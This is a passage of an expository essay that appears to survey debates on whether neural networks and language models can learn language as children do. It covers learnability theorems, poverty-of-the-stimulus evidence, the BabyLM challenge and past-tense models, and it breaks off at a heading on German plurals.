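Suppose the list starts with all positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4. The unknown language is the even numbers, and the learner has seen 4 and 8, which rule out the multiples of 3. The other three languages are nested, so the learner picks from the innermost one and outputs a multiple of 4, such as 12. The multiples of 4 are the wrong language, but the output is correct because 12 is even.

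The general proof follows the same pattern. The true language is somewhere on the list. Examples eventually rule out every earlier language that lacks any of the true language's strings, and after that the true language is critical. Every critical language further down the list is contained in the true one, so all its strings are safe.

The drawback is that the learner may end up using only a narrow part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early mistakes to a language model's "hallucinations" (false but plausible outputs) and its later narrowness to "mode collapse" (too little variety in the output). They left open whether every such learner must give up some range to be correct. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that this is true for a large family of language models.

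These results weaken one argument for expecting machines to fail. A machine that cannot identify English from text alone might still learn to produce only good English sentences. The results also support Chomsky's long-held distinction between competence and performance, since a system can perform perfectly without having found the right grammar. But the main theorem sets no limit on how long the learner may take, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't claim that language models use their algorithm.

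### Why every learner needs a bias

All the successful learners so far start with a bias or with information about the possible languages. Horning's learner and Chater and Vitányi's favor simpler hypotheses, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's is given a list of candidate languages in advance.

A small example shows why this is unavoidable. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. A rule that says yes or no to each combination can therefore take 256 forms. Suppose a learner has seen the right verdict for six of the combinations. Four rules still fit, and for each of the two remaining combinations, two of them say yes and two say no. A learner that treats all rules alike can only toss a coin. To do better it needs an inductive bias towards some rules, and it will then do worse if the true rule is one it disfavours. (The general version of this is called the no-free-lunch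 theorem.)

So Chomsky is right that a child must bring something to learning a language, and his better-informed critics agree. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* quotes Pinker's remark that "the mind cannot be a blank slate, because blank slates don't do anything".

A language model isn't a blank slate either, and the essay suggests that its biases come partly from a process like natural selection. Researchers and companies have tried many designs, compared them on tests of language and other skills, and developed the most successful ones further. The surviving designs are therefore good at learning language partly because people selected them for it. If so, the success of language models doesn't show that children could learn language without a bias towards it. To show that, one would have to choose learners at random from those without such a bias and find that they learn language as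 children do from the same input. The essay reports no attempt to do this.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ChatGPT refuted Chomsky just by being fluent. But it may exaggerate how closely selection has fitted these networks to language. Engineers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well on images and proteins, and Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. A design that suits such different data presumably has a fairly general bias. The essay replies that one large network could contain separate parts that handle different kinds of data in different ways. That is possible, but if those parts form during training, they are learned rather than built in by the designers.

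Because learning requires bias, no learner can be equally good at all languages. This also affects the complaint by Chomsky and colleagues that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. The complaint depends on whether a network's preferences resemble ours, which only experiments can show. For the engineering claim, the source of a useful bias is irrelevant, whether it is genes, selection among designs or luck.

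### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

Gold's theorem is about learning a language exactly, with no limit on how long this takes. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved a result about machines that need only be roughly human-like but must be built in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to produce a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia learns from examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Most of the assumptions are generous:

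- Human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists.
- The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, and Ingenia can collect them freely.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program has to fit into a certain amount of memory, called K. Ingenia can buy more memory, but then has to solve the same problem for a larger K.
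- The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices. Ingenia may consider only programs that run fast, so the difficulty is in finding the program and not in running it.
- The program has to do only slightly better than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours suit a situation, a random choice is right 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by a small margin. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time, either.

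If a description of the situation takes *n* bits, this "small" margin must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed number *d*, once *n* is large enough.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's problem is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A method that takes n³ steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps both need about a thousand steps when *n* = 10, but when *n* = 100 the first needs a million and the second needs more than 10³⁰.

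Their proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given samples that each pair a string of bits with a yes or a no, the task is to determine whether a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions in computer science.

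Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the programs it produced on new samples. If the best program beat chance, the perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, the perfect program almost certainly would not exist. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia has no fast learning method.

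Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will behave very differently from people under careful testing. They accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle, so they are making the engineering claim. Their version is much stronger than Chomsky's or Pinker's because it covers every future method of learning from human behaviour.

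### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. Ingenia's method has to work only on examples of human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it also works on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not have anything to do with people. If "AI-by-Learning" means learning from arbitrary samples, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

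Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behaviour with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a well-known collection. The mathematics would stay the same, so the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The proof's only condition on the samples is that a fast process must be able to produce them. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little. For example, a fast process can scramble messages with a cryptographic function so that nobody can learn to unscramble them. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs of natural scenes have regular structure, which is why networks with a suitable bias learn to recognise what is in them.

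One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including scrambling messages, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper, the examples could include their written steps, which might make the procedure easy to learn. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, we can conclude very little from a failure to learn the procedure.

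The generous assumptions don't fix the proof either. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the real problem must be even harder than Ingenia's, because real data are messy. But Ingenia's problem replaces human behaviour with arbitrary samples, which may make it harder by more than all the simplifications make it easier.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It resembles Johnson's objection to the nativist use of Gold's theorem, because the proof and the nativist argument both apply a worst-case result to the cases people actually meet. Children also learn to behave like the people around them, partly from examples. Whatever biases they were born with, they could not do this if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst samples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

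The low bar for success creates another problem, because a chatbot that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France already does far better than a random string of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues hold that existing systems still fail their standard, because errors get out of control as situations become more complex. But their theorem describes how the difficulty grows as *n* increases without limit, and doesn't give a value of *n* at which any particular machine must fail.

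None of this proves that machines can learn to behave like people. Guerzhoy says that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable, and that a suitable bias for learning it may never be found. Van Rooij and Guest still hold their claim. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a press release about a later paper, van Rooij repeats that no amount of training will give AI systems human-level cognition.

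Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and call artificial general intelligence "mathematically impossible", which comes close to the in-principle claim. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can make will capture, partly because such systems are *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that past averages do not reliably predict the future. That may well rule out exact prediction, but flexibility does not require exact prediction, so they also need to show why a machine could not cope without it as people do.

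## Evidence from children, and from networks given a child's share of language

The theorems show that a child must bring some bias to learning a language, but not what that bias is. Chomsky's best-known argument that it is grammatical rests on English yes-no questions. Psychologists have tested this argument on children since the 1980s, and computer scientists have more recently tested it on neural networks trained on about as much language as a child hears.

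### The argument in steps

Call the rule that moves the first "is" of a statement the *linear rule*, and the one that moves the "is" of the main clause, as in "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?", the *structural rule*. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument then runs as follows, in a version close to the one set out by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*:

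1. A child learning English has to find the structural rule among many possible rules, including the linear one.
2. Almost all the questions she hears fit both rules.
3. Nobody tells her that the linear rule is wrong, and she seldom or never hears the sentences that would show it.
4. Children nevertheless arrive at the structural rule.
5. A learner with no prior preference between the rules could not do this reliably from such evidence.
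6. So children have an inborn preference for structural rules, and this preference is specific to language.

Steps 3 and 4 are factual claims that people can check by recording and questioning families. Step 5 is harder to check, because other sentences might give children indirect evidence of the right rule. Step 6 makes the further claim that the preference is specific to language. But people also group things within things when they look at a scene or plan a journey, so a child might apply a general habit of grouping to sentences.

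### What children say to Jabba the Hutt

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested step 4 on 30 children between 3 years 2 months and 5 years 11 months old. The children asked questions of a doll of Jabba the Hutt, a character from *Star Wars*. An experimenter would say, for example, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The request has the words in statement order, so the child has to form the question herself.

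The children found this hard. Yang and colleagues give success rates of 38 per cent for children up to 4 years 7 months and 80 per cent for the older ones. Children often said the verb twice, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" But Crain and Nakayama reported no child who said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the linear rule requires.

The doubled verb is ambiguous evidence because both verbs in that sentence are "is", so the child could have copied either one. In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine ran similar experiments and found that children do occasionally make the linear mistake, and that the doubling errors depended partly on which words often occur next to each other in speech. They concluded that the data do not support an innate constraint.

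Linear mistakes are still very rare, so step 4 is well supported if it means that children strongly favour the structural rule. It is less clear that they favour it from the start, because the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's study had heard English for more than three years and might have learned the rule in that time.

### How often children hear the decisive sentences

Chomsky once suggested that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that settles the matter. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz looked for such sentences and found them in the *Wall Street Journal*, in literature and arguably in speech to children. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences make up less than 0.1 per cent of what children hear. They found evidence for some other rules, which children master at about the same age, in roughly 1 per cent of sentences.

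These findings are compatible. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues report in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) that sentences in a large collection of North American speech to children average five words. At that length, ten million words, a low estimate of what a child hears by the age of three, would be two million sentences. If only 0.1 per cent of those were decisive, the child would still hear 2,000 decisive sentences, or nearly two a day. A learner that noticed each one and drew the right conclusion would need very few, while a learner that adjusted slightly after each sentence might need far more than 2,000. Counting decisive sentences therefore can't settle step 5 without a theory of how the child learns.

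Children might also not need the decisive sentences, because other sentences provide *indirect evidence*. For instance, if "he" can replace "the man who is hungry" in many sentences, that suggests the five words form a unit. Yang and colleagues tested this idea by training neural networks on two versions of the same text, one with the decisive sentences and one without. Removing them had no consistent effect, so for these networks, at least, the dispute over how often the sentences occur was irrelevant.

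### Deaf children who go beyond their input

The stimulus is much poorer for a deaf child whose hearing parents do not sign. Such children often invent gestures, called *home sign*, to communicate with their families. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have studied these children since the 1970s. They found that the children combine gestures in regular orders, such as putting the thing acted on before the action, and that their mothers' gestures are less systematic. Deaf children in America and Taiwan made similar combinations, although they had never met.

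In Nicaragua, deaf children had little contact with one another until a special education school opened in Managua in 1977. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, but the pupils developed their own sign language, and each new group learned it from older pupils.

Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek (2004) compared these groups by asking signers to describe events in a cartoon, such as a cat rolling down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans usually showed the rolling and the descent in one gesture, and so did many of the first pupils. Pupils who had arrived later mostly made one sign for rolling and then another for going down. Separate signs are more useful because signers can combine "rolling" with "up" or "down" with "walking". These younger children introduced a kind of structure that was much less common in the signing they learned from.

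In *The Language Instinct*, Pinker described the Nicaraguan case as a language born before scientists' eyes. The case is better evidence for a bias than the yes-no questions are, since a child cannot have copied what the people she learned from did not do. But it does not show that the bias is grammatical, because breaking an event into reusable parts helps in thinking about many things. Home sign also remains much simpler than a full language, and the Nicaraguan children needed one another, and several groups of pupils, to develop anything more complex.

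Language models have never been given a comparable task. They are trained on text that already has a full grammar, and they are rewarded for matching that text, including any irregularities. Training a network to predict the first pupils' signs would not obviously lead it to produce the later pupils' more orderly signing. This supports the scientific claim, though engineers could train a network for a different purpose, such as communicating successfully.

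### Checking Pinker's 10,000 years

The most quoted difference between children and networks is how much language they need. In the exchange that Aaronson published, Pinker put GPT-3's training data at half a trillion words, or 10,000 years of speech.

The division is correct if the speaker produces 95 words a minute day and night, but the half-trillion figure is too high. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes a collection of about 500 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), of which the model processed 300 billion during training. Four tokens typically equal three words, so 300 billion tokens is about 225 billion words, or 4,500 years of speech at Pinker's pace.

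But Pinker overestimated how much language a child hears, because children don't hear speech continuously for three years. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, and Yedetore and colleagues cite one of 10 to 33 million by the age of three. Together, these estimates put a three-year-old's total between 6 and 33 million words, equivalent to six weeks to eight months of continuous speech. GPT-3 processed roughly 7,000 to 40,000 times as many words.

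The gap has since widened. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) say that developers now typically train large models on trillions of words, and each trillion adds about 20,000 years on Pinker's scale. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 225,000 years on Pinker's scale, and between 340,000 and 1.9 million times as many words as a three-year-old has heard.

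Word counts leave out much of what a child gets. She also hears tone of voice, sees what people are pointing at and finds out whether her own remarks work. Pinker points out that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television. Blind children learn language too, so sight is not essential, but contact with other people may be. Nobody knows how much text this experience is equivalent to, so the true ratio of GPT-3's input to a child's is uncertain. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the gap to disappear, so Pinker's conclusion that GPT-3 did not learn language as children do is secure.

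### What a network can show about a child

Networks can help test step 5 because researchers know what is built into them and control their training data. If a network with no built-in preference for grammatical structure learned the structural rule from about as much language as a child receives, step 5 would be false. Children might still learn the rule in a different way, but innate grammar would no longer be needed to explain how they could learn it.

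A failure is harder to interpret. It shows that this network needed something more, but that could be a preference for structural rules, a better general method of learning, or information that the transcripts leave out.

In 2020 R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen studied how a network's design affects which grammatical rules it learns. They trained networks to turn statements into questions in a small artificial version of English. Every training example fitted both a structural rule, which moves the main verb, and a simpler rule, which moves the first verb. They then tested the networks on statements in which the first verb was not the main one. Every design feature they varied affected the results, even those with no clear connection to grammar. But only networks that processed each sentence along its grammatical tree consistently learned structural rules, both for questions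 and in a second task about verb tenses.

This result depends on how the network learns, which weakens its apparent support for Chomsky. Yang and colleagues list later studies in which ordinary networks did better after much longer training, or after learning to predict the next word instead of converting sentences. Most of those studies also used artificial sentences, so they don't show what a network would learn from real speech.

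### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues took transcripts of conversations with North American children from CHILDES, a public archive, and removed what the children said, which left 9.6 million words. They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on about 90 per cent of this text. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary.

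The networks learned to predict words well, and many did well on other points of grammar. The researchers then gave them sets of six possible questions. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Because "has" and "did" are different words, the question shows which verb was moved, which is unclear when both verbs are "is". The networks most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first verb at the front but deletes the main one from its old position. They chose the correct form second least often. Only about a quarter of their choices were free of any influence from the linear rule.

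In a second experiment, the networks were trained on 10,870 statements paired with the matching questions. They chose the right first word for new everyday questions almost every time. When the two rules gave different results, the networks followed the linear one more often than the structural one. With some pairs of verbs they followed neither rule, and put the same verb first wherever it stood in the statement. Linguists had rarely considered such rules tied to particular words, which a child also has to avoid.

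So a learner can master nearly all the questions in a child's surroundings and still get the unusual ones wrong, as step 5 predicts. Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that only a learner with a bias towards hierarchy will succeed. They reason that LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners available for language, so these networks would probably have found any clear evidence for the structural rule in the speech.

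That inference is weaker than the experiment. Engineers developed transformers for very large amounts of data, so these models may generalize poorly from small amounts, whether about grammar or anything else. The models in the experiment were also trained on text alone, and the amount was near the low end of what a three-year-old hears.

### The BabyLM challenge

If the problem is that these networks waste data, a better design might learn more from the same number of words. The annual BabyLM challenge has encouraged researchers to look for such a design since 2023. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words of training text. The larger limit exceeds estimates of what children hear by the age of five, which range from 6 to 60 million words.

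The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, like "The keys are lost" and "The keys is lost". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Individual people agree with the intended answers nearly 90 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of a group matches them 96 per cent of the time. In the rounds that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best scores were 81 per cent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent for those trained on 100 million.

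These scores are impressive for so little text, but the winning model, GPT-BERT, did not learn under childlike conditions. Only about a tenth of its text was speech to children. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a large language model that had itself learned from far more text than any child hears. In the early rounds, developers could also train a model on the same text as many times as they liked, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

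For the third round, in 2025, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32 models took part. None of the new entries trained on 100 million words beat the versions of GPT-BERT that the organisers had retrained under the new limit. One entry trained on 10 million words was slightly better than the retrained GPT-BERT versions at language tasks.

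BabyLM's fourth round, part of the EMNLP 2026 conference, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). The best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). In July the organisers' two reference models for the 10-million-word track had scores of 65 and 72 per cent, and *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model that reached 71 per cent with less than half the weights of the higher-scoring one. Scores from different rounds aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a breakthrough in grammar.

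Knowledge of the world lags much further behind. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) presents the 100-million-word entry that then scored highest on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about objects, places and people. Its score was 59.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A five-year-old knows a great deal about such things, and presumably learned much of it by means other than listening.

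*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the competition's first round, attributes the most consistent gains to changes in network design, training tasks and preparation of the text. Few of these changes involved any grammar. This weakens the argument for innate grammar from Yedetore's networks, because it shows that general-purpose learners differ a lot in how much they learn from the same number of words. More computing power may also help. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) links it to higher scores, although the organisers found no such link in the main tracks a year later.

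The second lesson is that presenting simple sentences before complicated ones, roughly as childhood does, brought no consistent benefit, though many teams tried it. Speech to children is also not reliably better training material than other text. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which such speech gave no consistent advantage for grammar in English, French or German. The mixture of sources does matter, but its effect depends on the skill tested. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), small models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM collection beat models trained on encyclopaedia text by 7 or 8 points on BLiMP, but were about 20 points worse at tracking which objects were in which box.

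Bazin and colleagues infer that networks and children learn by different computations, since a good model of a child should benefit from a child's surroundings. This is plausible, but it assumes that children benefit a lot from speech addressed to them, and the researchers themselves mention that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it. They have a stronger case for rejecting the popular claim that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Models that learn from trillions of words do not address the argument, and models trained on a child's share of language have not yet done well enough to refute it.

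### Words that depend on distant words

BLiMP mostly tests common constructions, whereas Chomsky's argument concerns rules for which children hear little evidence. Many of these rules govern how a question word relates to a gap later in the sentence. In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", "what" stands for the thing devoured, so there is a gap after "devoured" where its object would normally go. If "that" replaces "what", the sentence sounds incomplete. Some phrases, known as *islands*, do not allow such gaps. One can say "He trusted Jack after seeing Mary" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"

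Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy measured the probability that language models gave to the words following a gap. An earlier question word raised that probability, even when it was far from the gap, but the effect weakened inside islands. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned this pattern without inborn grammar, and that the pattern therefore does not support the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

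Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied with harder cases. When "and" joins two phrases, a question word must usually have a gap in both or in neither. "I know who Mary met yesterday and will hug tomorrow" is grammatical, but "I know who Mary met yesterday and will hug you tomorrow" is not. Networks trained on roughly as much text as a child hears did not reliably prefer the grammatical sentences. When they added artificial examples of these constructions to one network's training text, it improved considerably. So the network could represent the pattern, but the natural text had apparently contained too little evidence of it.

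That extra experiment makes this one of the better tests of step 5. Its weak point is that the human judgements come from adults, who have heard and read far more than a small child. If children master these sentences only at twelve, a network should get twelve years' worth of language, including books.

Yang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by choosing four constructions that children have learned, or nearly learned, by about age six. They trained networks on 10 to 100 million words, and the smaller sets were mostly speech. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which their transformers ranked the grammatical version higher; guessing would again give 50. GPT-2, from 2019, has a similar design but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, roughly seven billion words.

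| Construction | 10 million words, decisive sentences removed | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no questions | 56 | 52 | 79 |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 53 | 73 | 78 |
| Islands | 68 | 82 | 95 |
| "Want to" and "wanna" | 78 | 92 | 44 |

The last row concerns a rule that allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?" GPT-2 probably failed there because people rarely write "wanna".

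All four of the small transformer's scores are above chance, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that it learned structural regularities without decisive sentences. This is hard to accept for yes-no questions, on which it scored 56 per cent. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous four, and does not represent phrases, scored 61 per cent in their tests with the same 10 million words. The transformer's score may therefore come from familiar word sequences.

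The networks' lack of improvement is more telling. The transformers did no better on yes-no questions with ten times as much text, whereas children went from 38 to 80 per cent correct within about two years. The children's and networks' scores measure different things, since the children had to produce whole questions and the networks only had to choose. With "himself" and "herself", children rose from 58 per cent at about age four to 89 per cent at six, while the networks were still at 73 per cent after 100 million words. The difficulty goes away with enough text, and GPT-5.4, a large recent model, scored above 90 per cent on every type of sentence in the test.

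### Words and pictures from one child

All these networks learned from text alone, which leaves out what the words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The network received some 600,000 images and transcripts of 37,500 remarks made around him, and learned which images and remarks went together.

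Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of objects or of how words get their meanings. So a small part of one child's experience is enough for a general learner to connect some nouns with things. Vong's test did not cover grammar, so it does not bear on the argument about yes-no questions.

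The BabyLM results so far do not show that pictures help with grammar too, though they might be expected to, because seeing a hungry man order dinner shows which words belong together. In the second round, no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' own models. This may be more because images and text are hard to combine than because seeing is of little use.

### Building in a bias beforehand

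If networks lack a bias that children have, engineers could try to supply it. McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) did this without writing any grammar into the network. They generated many small artificial languages from simple ingredients, including recursion, and trained a network on them one after another. After each language, they adjusted the network's starting weights so that it would learn the next one from fewer examples. The resulting starting weights favour languages made from those ingredients, much as universal grammar is supposed to favour human languages.

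The trained network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples, which ordinary networks cannot do. When it then learned English from speech to children, its advantage over an ordinary network was small. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers focused on this small advantage in a published comment. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, write that the built-in bias does not make networks much more efficient with data.

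Yang and colleagues tested three other biases, with similar results. They trained one network on strings of matching brackets before training it on English, made a second give more weight to words that are close together in the grammatical tree, and made a third give more weight to recent words at first, as a child with a short memory might. The biases, above all the one based on grammatical trees, improved general scores on tests like BLiMP. The gains on the four constructions in the table were small and uneven, and no bias helped with all four.

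These results are awkward for both sides. Anyone who thinks that children need only a preference for hierarchical structure has to explain why it helps networks so little. Chomsky's followers can answer that universal grammar contains more than that preference, but they then have to specify what else it contains, in enough detail for someone to build it into a network. Their critics can say that what the networks lack is not grammatical, but they have not built a network that learns like a child either.

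### Whether a hungry learner is a limited one

The evidence from quantities of input therefore supports the scientific claim about as well as one could ask. It is less obvious why needing so much data should limit what a machine can eventually do. Every child has to learn language from scratch within a few years, from the people around her, whereas a company can train a network once, on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and then copy the result. If the network learns the structural rule, it makes no practical difference that a child would have learned it sooner.

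The need for data becomes a limit where data are scarce. The BabyBabelLM collection covers more than 45 languages, and for the least documented of them its target is only a million words. A robot learning to repair pipes can't train on a trillion examples of repairs. New situations are the extreme case, because by definition nobody has collected examples of them. Flexibility means coping with such situations, so a machine that needed thousands of examples of each new task would be inflexible however much it already knew.

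But what a network needs to learn its first language may be very different from what it needs afterwards. Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in a user's prompt, without any change to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models have read too little to do this robustly. They cite research by Catherine Olsson and others in which the mechanism for this ability appeared in networks only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least thirty times what a five-year-old has heard. Some of the benefit of training on so much text is therefore that the network learns new tasks faster. The engineering claim thus depends much less on how many words a model was trained on than on how many examples the trained model needs to learn a new task.

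## Experiments on whether neural networks learn rules

Knowing a rule is the quickest way to deal with a new case that it covers. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni point out in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) that once a person has learned the new adjective "daxy", she can use it in any number of sentences. She needs no examples of "not very daxy", because the rules of English apply to adjectives in general.

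A learner can also generalise by similarity, treating a new case like the old cases that most resemble it. This works less well as new cases become less familiar, which is when flexibility matters most. If neural networks could generalise only by similarity, that would support the engineering claim. Researchers have argued for forty years about whether networks are limited in this way, at first over the past tense of English verbs.

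### A network for the past tense

Regular English verbs form the past tense with -ed, which has three pronunciations, as in "sacked", "sagged" and "patted". The verb's last sound determines which one a speaker uses. A small minority of verbs, such as "go" and "sing", are irregular. People apply the regular pattern to verbs they have never heard, so they can't have memorised every past tense separately.

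In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that produced past tenses although nobody had given it any rules. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, explain how it worked:

1. The program broke each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of the word as a sound. "Cat", for example, would become edge-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-edge.
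2. It described each group by features of its sounds, such as whether they were vowels. Each feature had an input unit, which was either on or off.
3. A single layer of adjustable weights connected the input units to output units, which stood for the features of the past tense. Training adjusted the weights whenever an output unit was wrong.
4. Output features are not yet a word, so the researchers listed likely candidates for each verb, such as "broke" and "braked" for "break". They chose the candidate whose features were closest to the network's output.

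Rumelhart and McClelland's network tended to give similar past tenses to verbs that sound alike, because those verbs share features. It used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs, and no part of it represented "verb" or "add -ed". They offered the network as an alternative to the idea that speakers know rules without being aware of them.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published a long reply in 1988. These were among the faults they found:

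- The network preferred the correct past tense for only about 67 per cent of verbs, by their estimate.
- It made mistakes that people rarely make, such as "ated" for "eat" and "pang" for "ping". Children are much more likely to say "comed", which applies the regular pattern too widely.
- Groups of three sounds are a poor way to represent words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which contain exactly the same groups, so the network could not tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no groups in common, although they differ only in the order of two sounds.
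- Children often say "came", then "comed", then "came" again. The network imitated this only because the researchers trained it on irregular verbs first and then flooded it with regular ones. The proportion of regular verbs in speech to children does not change in this way.
- It could learn patterns that no language has, such as saying every word backwards.

Pinker and Prince thought that many of these failures would recur in any network without a component for handling symbols. Pinker's own account, later presented in his book *Words and Rules* (1999), uses two mechanisms. Memory stores irregular forms such as "came". If memory supplies no form, a rule adds -ed to the verb, whatever it sounds like. A child who says "comed" has learned the rule but failed to retrieve "came" in time.

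Memory in this account also works partly by analogy, which is why people sometimes suggest "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". The rule doesn't depend on resemblance, so a speaker can say that one politician "out-Gorbacheved" another although no familiar English verb sounds like "out-Gorbachev". Some studies found that language impairments could affect regular and irregular verbs separately, which would fit the idea of two mechanisms, but others have disputed this.

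### Trying again with modern networks

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the experiment with an *encoder-decoder*, a pair of networks in which one reads the verb sound by sound and the other writes the past tense sound by sound. This design needs neither groups of three sounds nor a list of candidates. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept about a tenth for the final test.

The network got 98.9 per cent of the unfamiliar regular verbs right. It scored only 29 per cent on unfamiliar irregular verbs, but nobody could be expected to guess that "go" becomes "went". All its mistakes on these verbs were regular forms like "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated". A few of its mistakes with regular verbs were odder, such as "drooled" as the past tense of "drawl". A rule-learning program tested for comparison got every regular verb right and every irregular verb wrong, including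 the irregular verbs in its training data.

So Pinker and Prince were right about the 1986 network but wrong to expect such poor performance from every network without built-in symbols. Kirov and Cotterell also tested whether the newer network forms past tenses as people do, by comparing its probabilities with the past tenses that people had given for invented verbs. The rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule-learning program.

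That advantage did not hold up well. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights, ten of them on a slightly larger set of verbs. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people on regular forms of invented verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Treating 50 copies as 50 different speakers helped only a little. The older rule-learning program agreed with people better on 6 of 8 measures.

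This is evidence against the network as a model of people, but it does not fully support Pinker's account, which has one general rule and a memory. The more successful program learns many rules, each for verbs with certain sounds and each with its own level of confidence, and uses them for both regular and irregular forms. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, who created the program, found that people's judgements of regular forms also vary with the sound of the verb, whereas a single rule would treat all verbs alike.

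### German plurals

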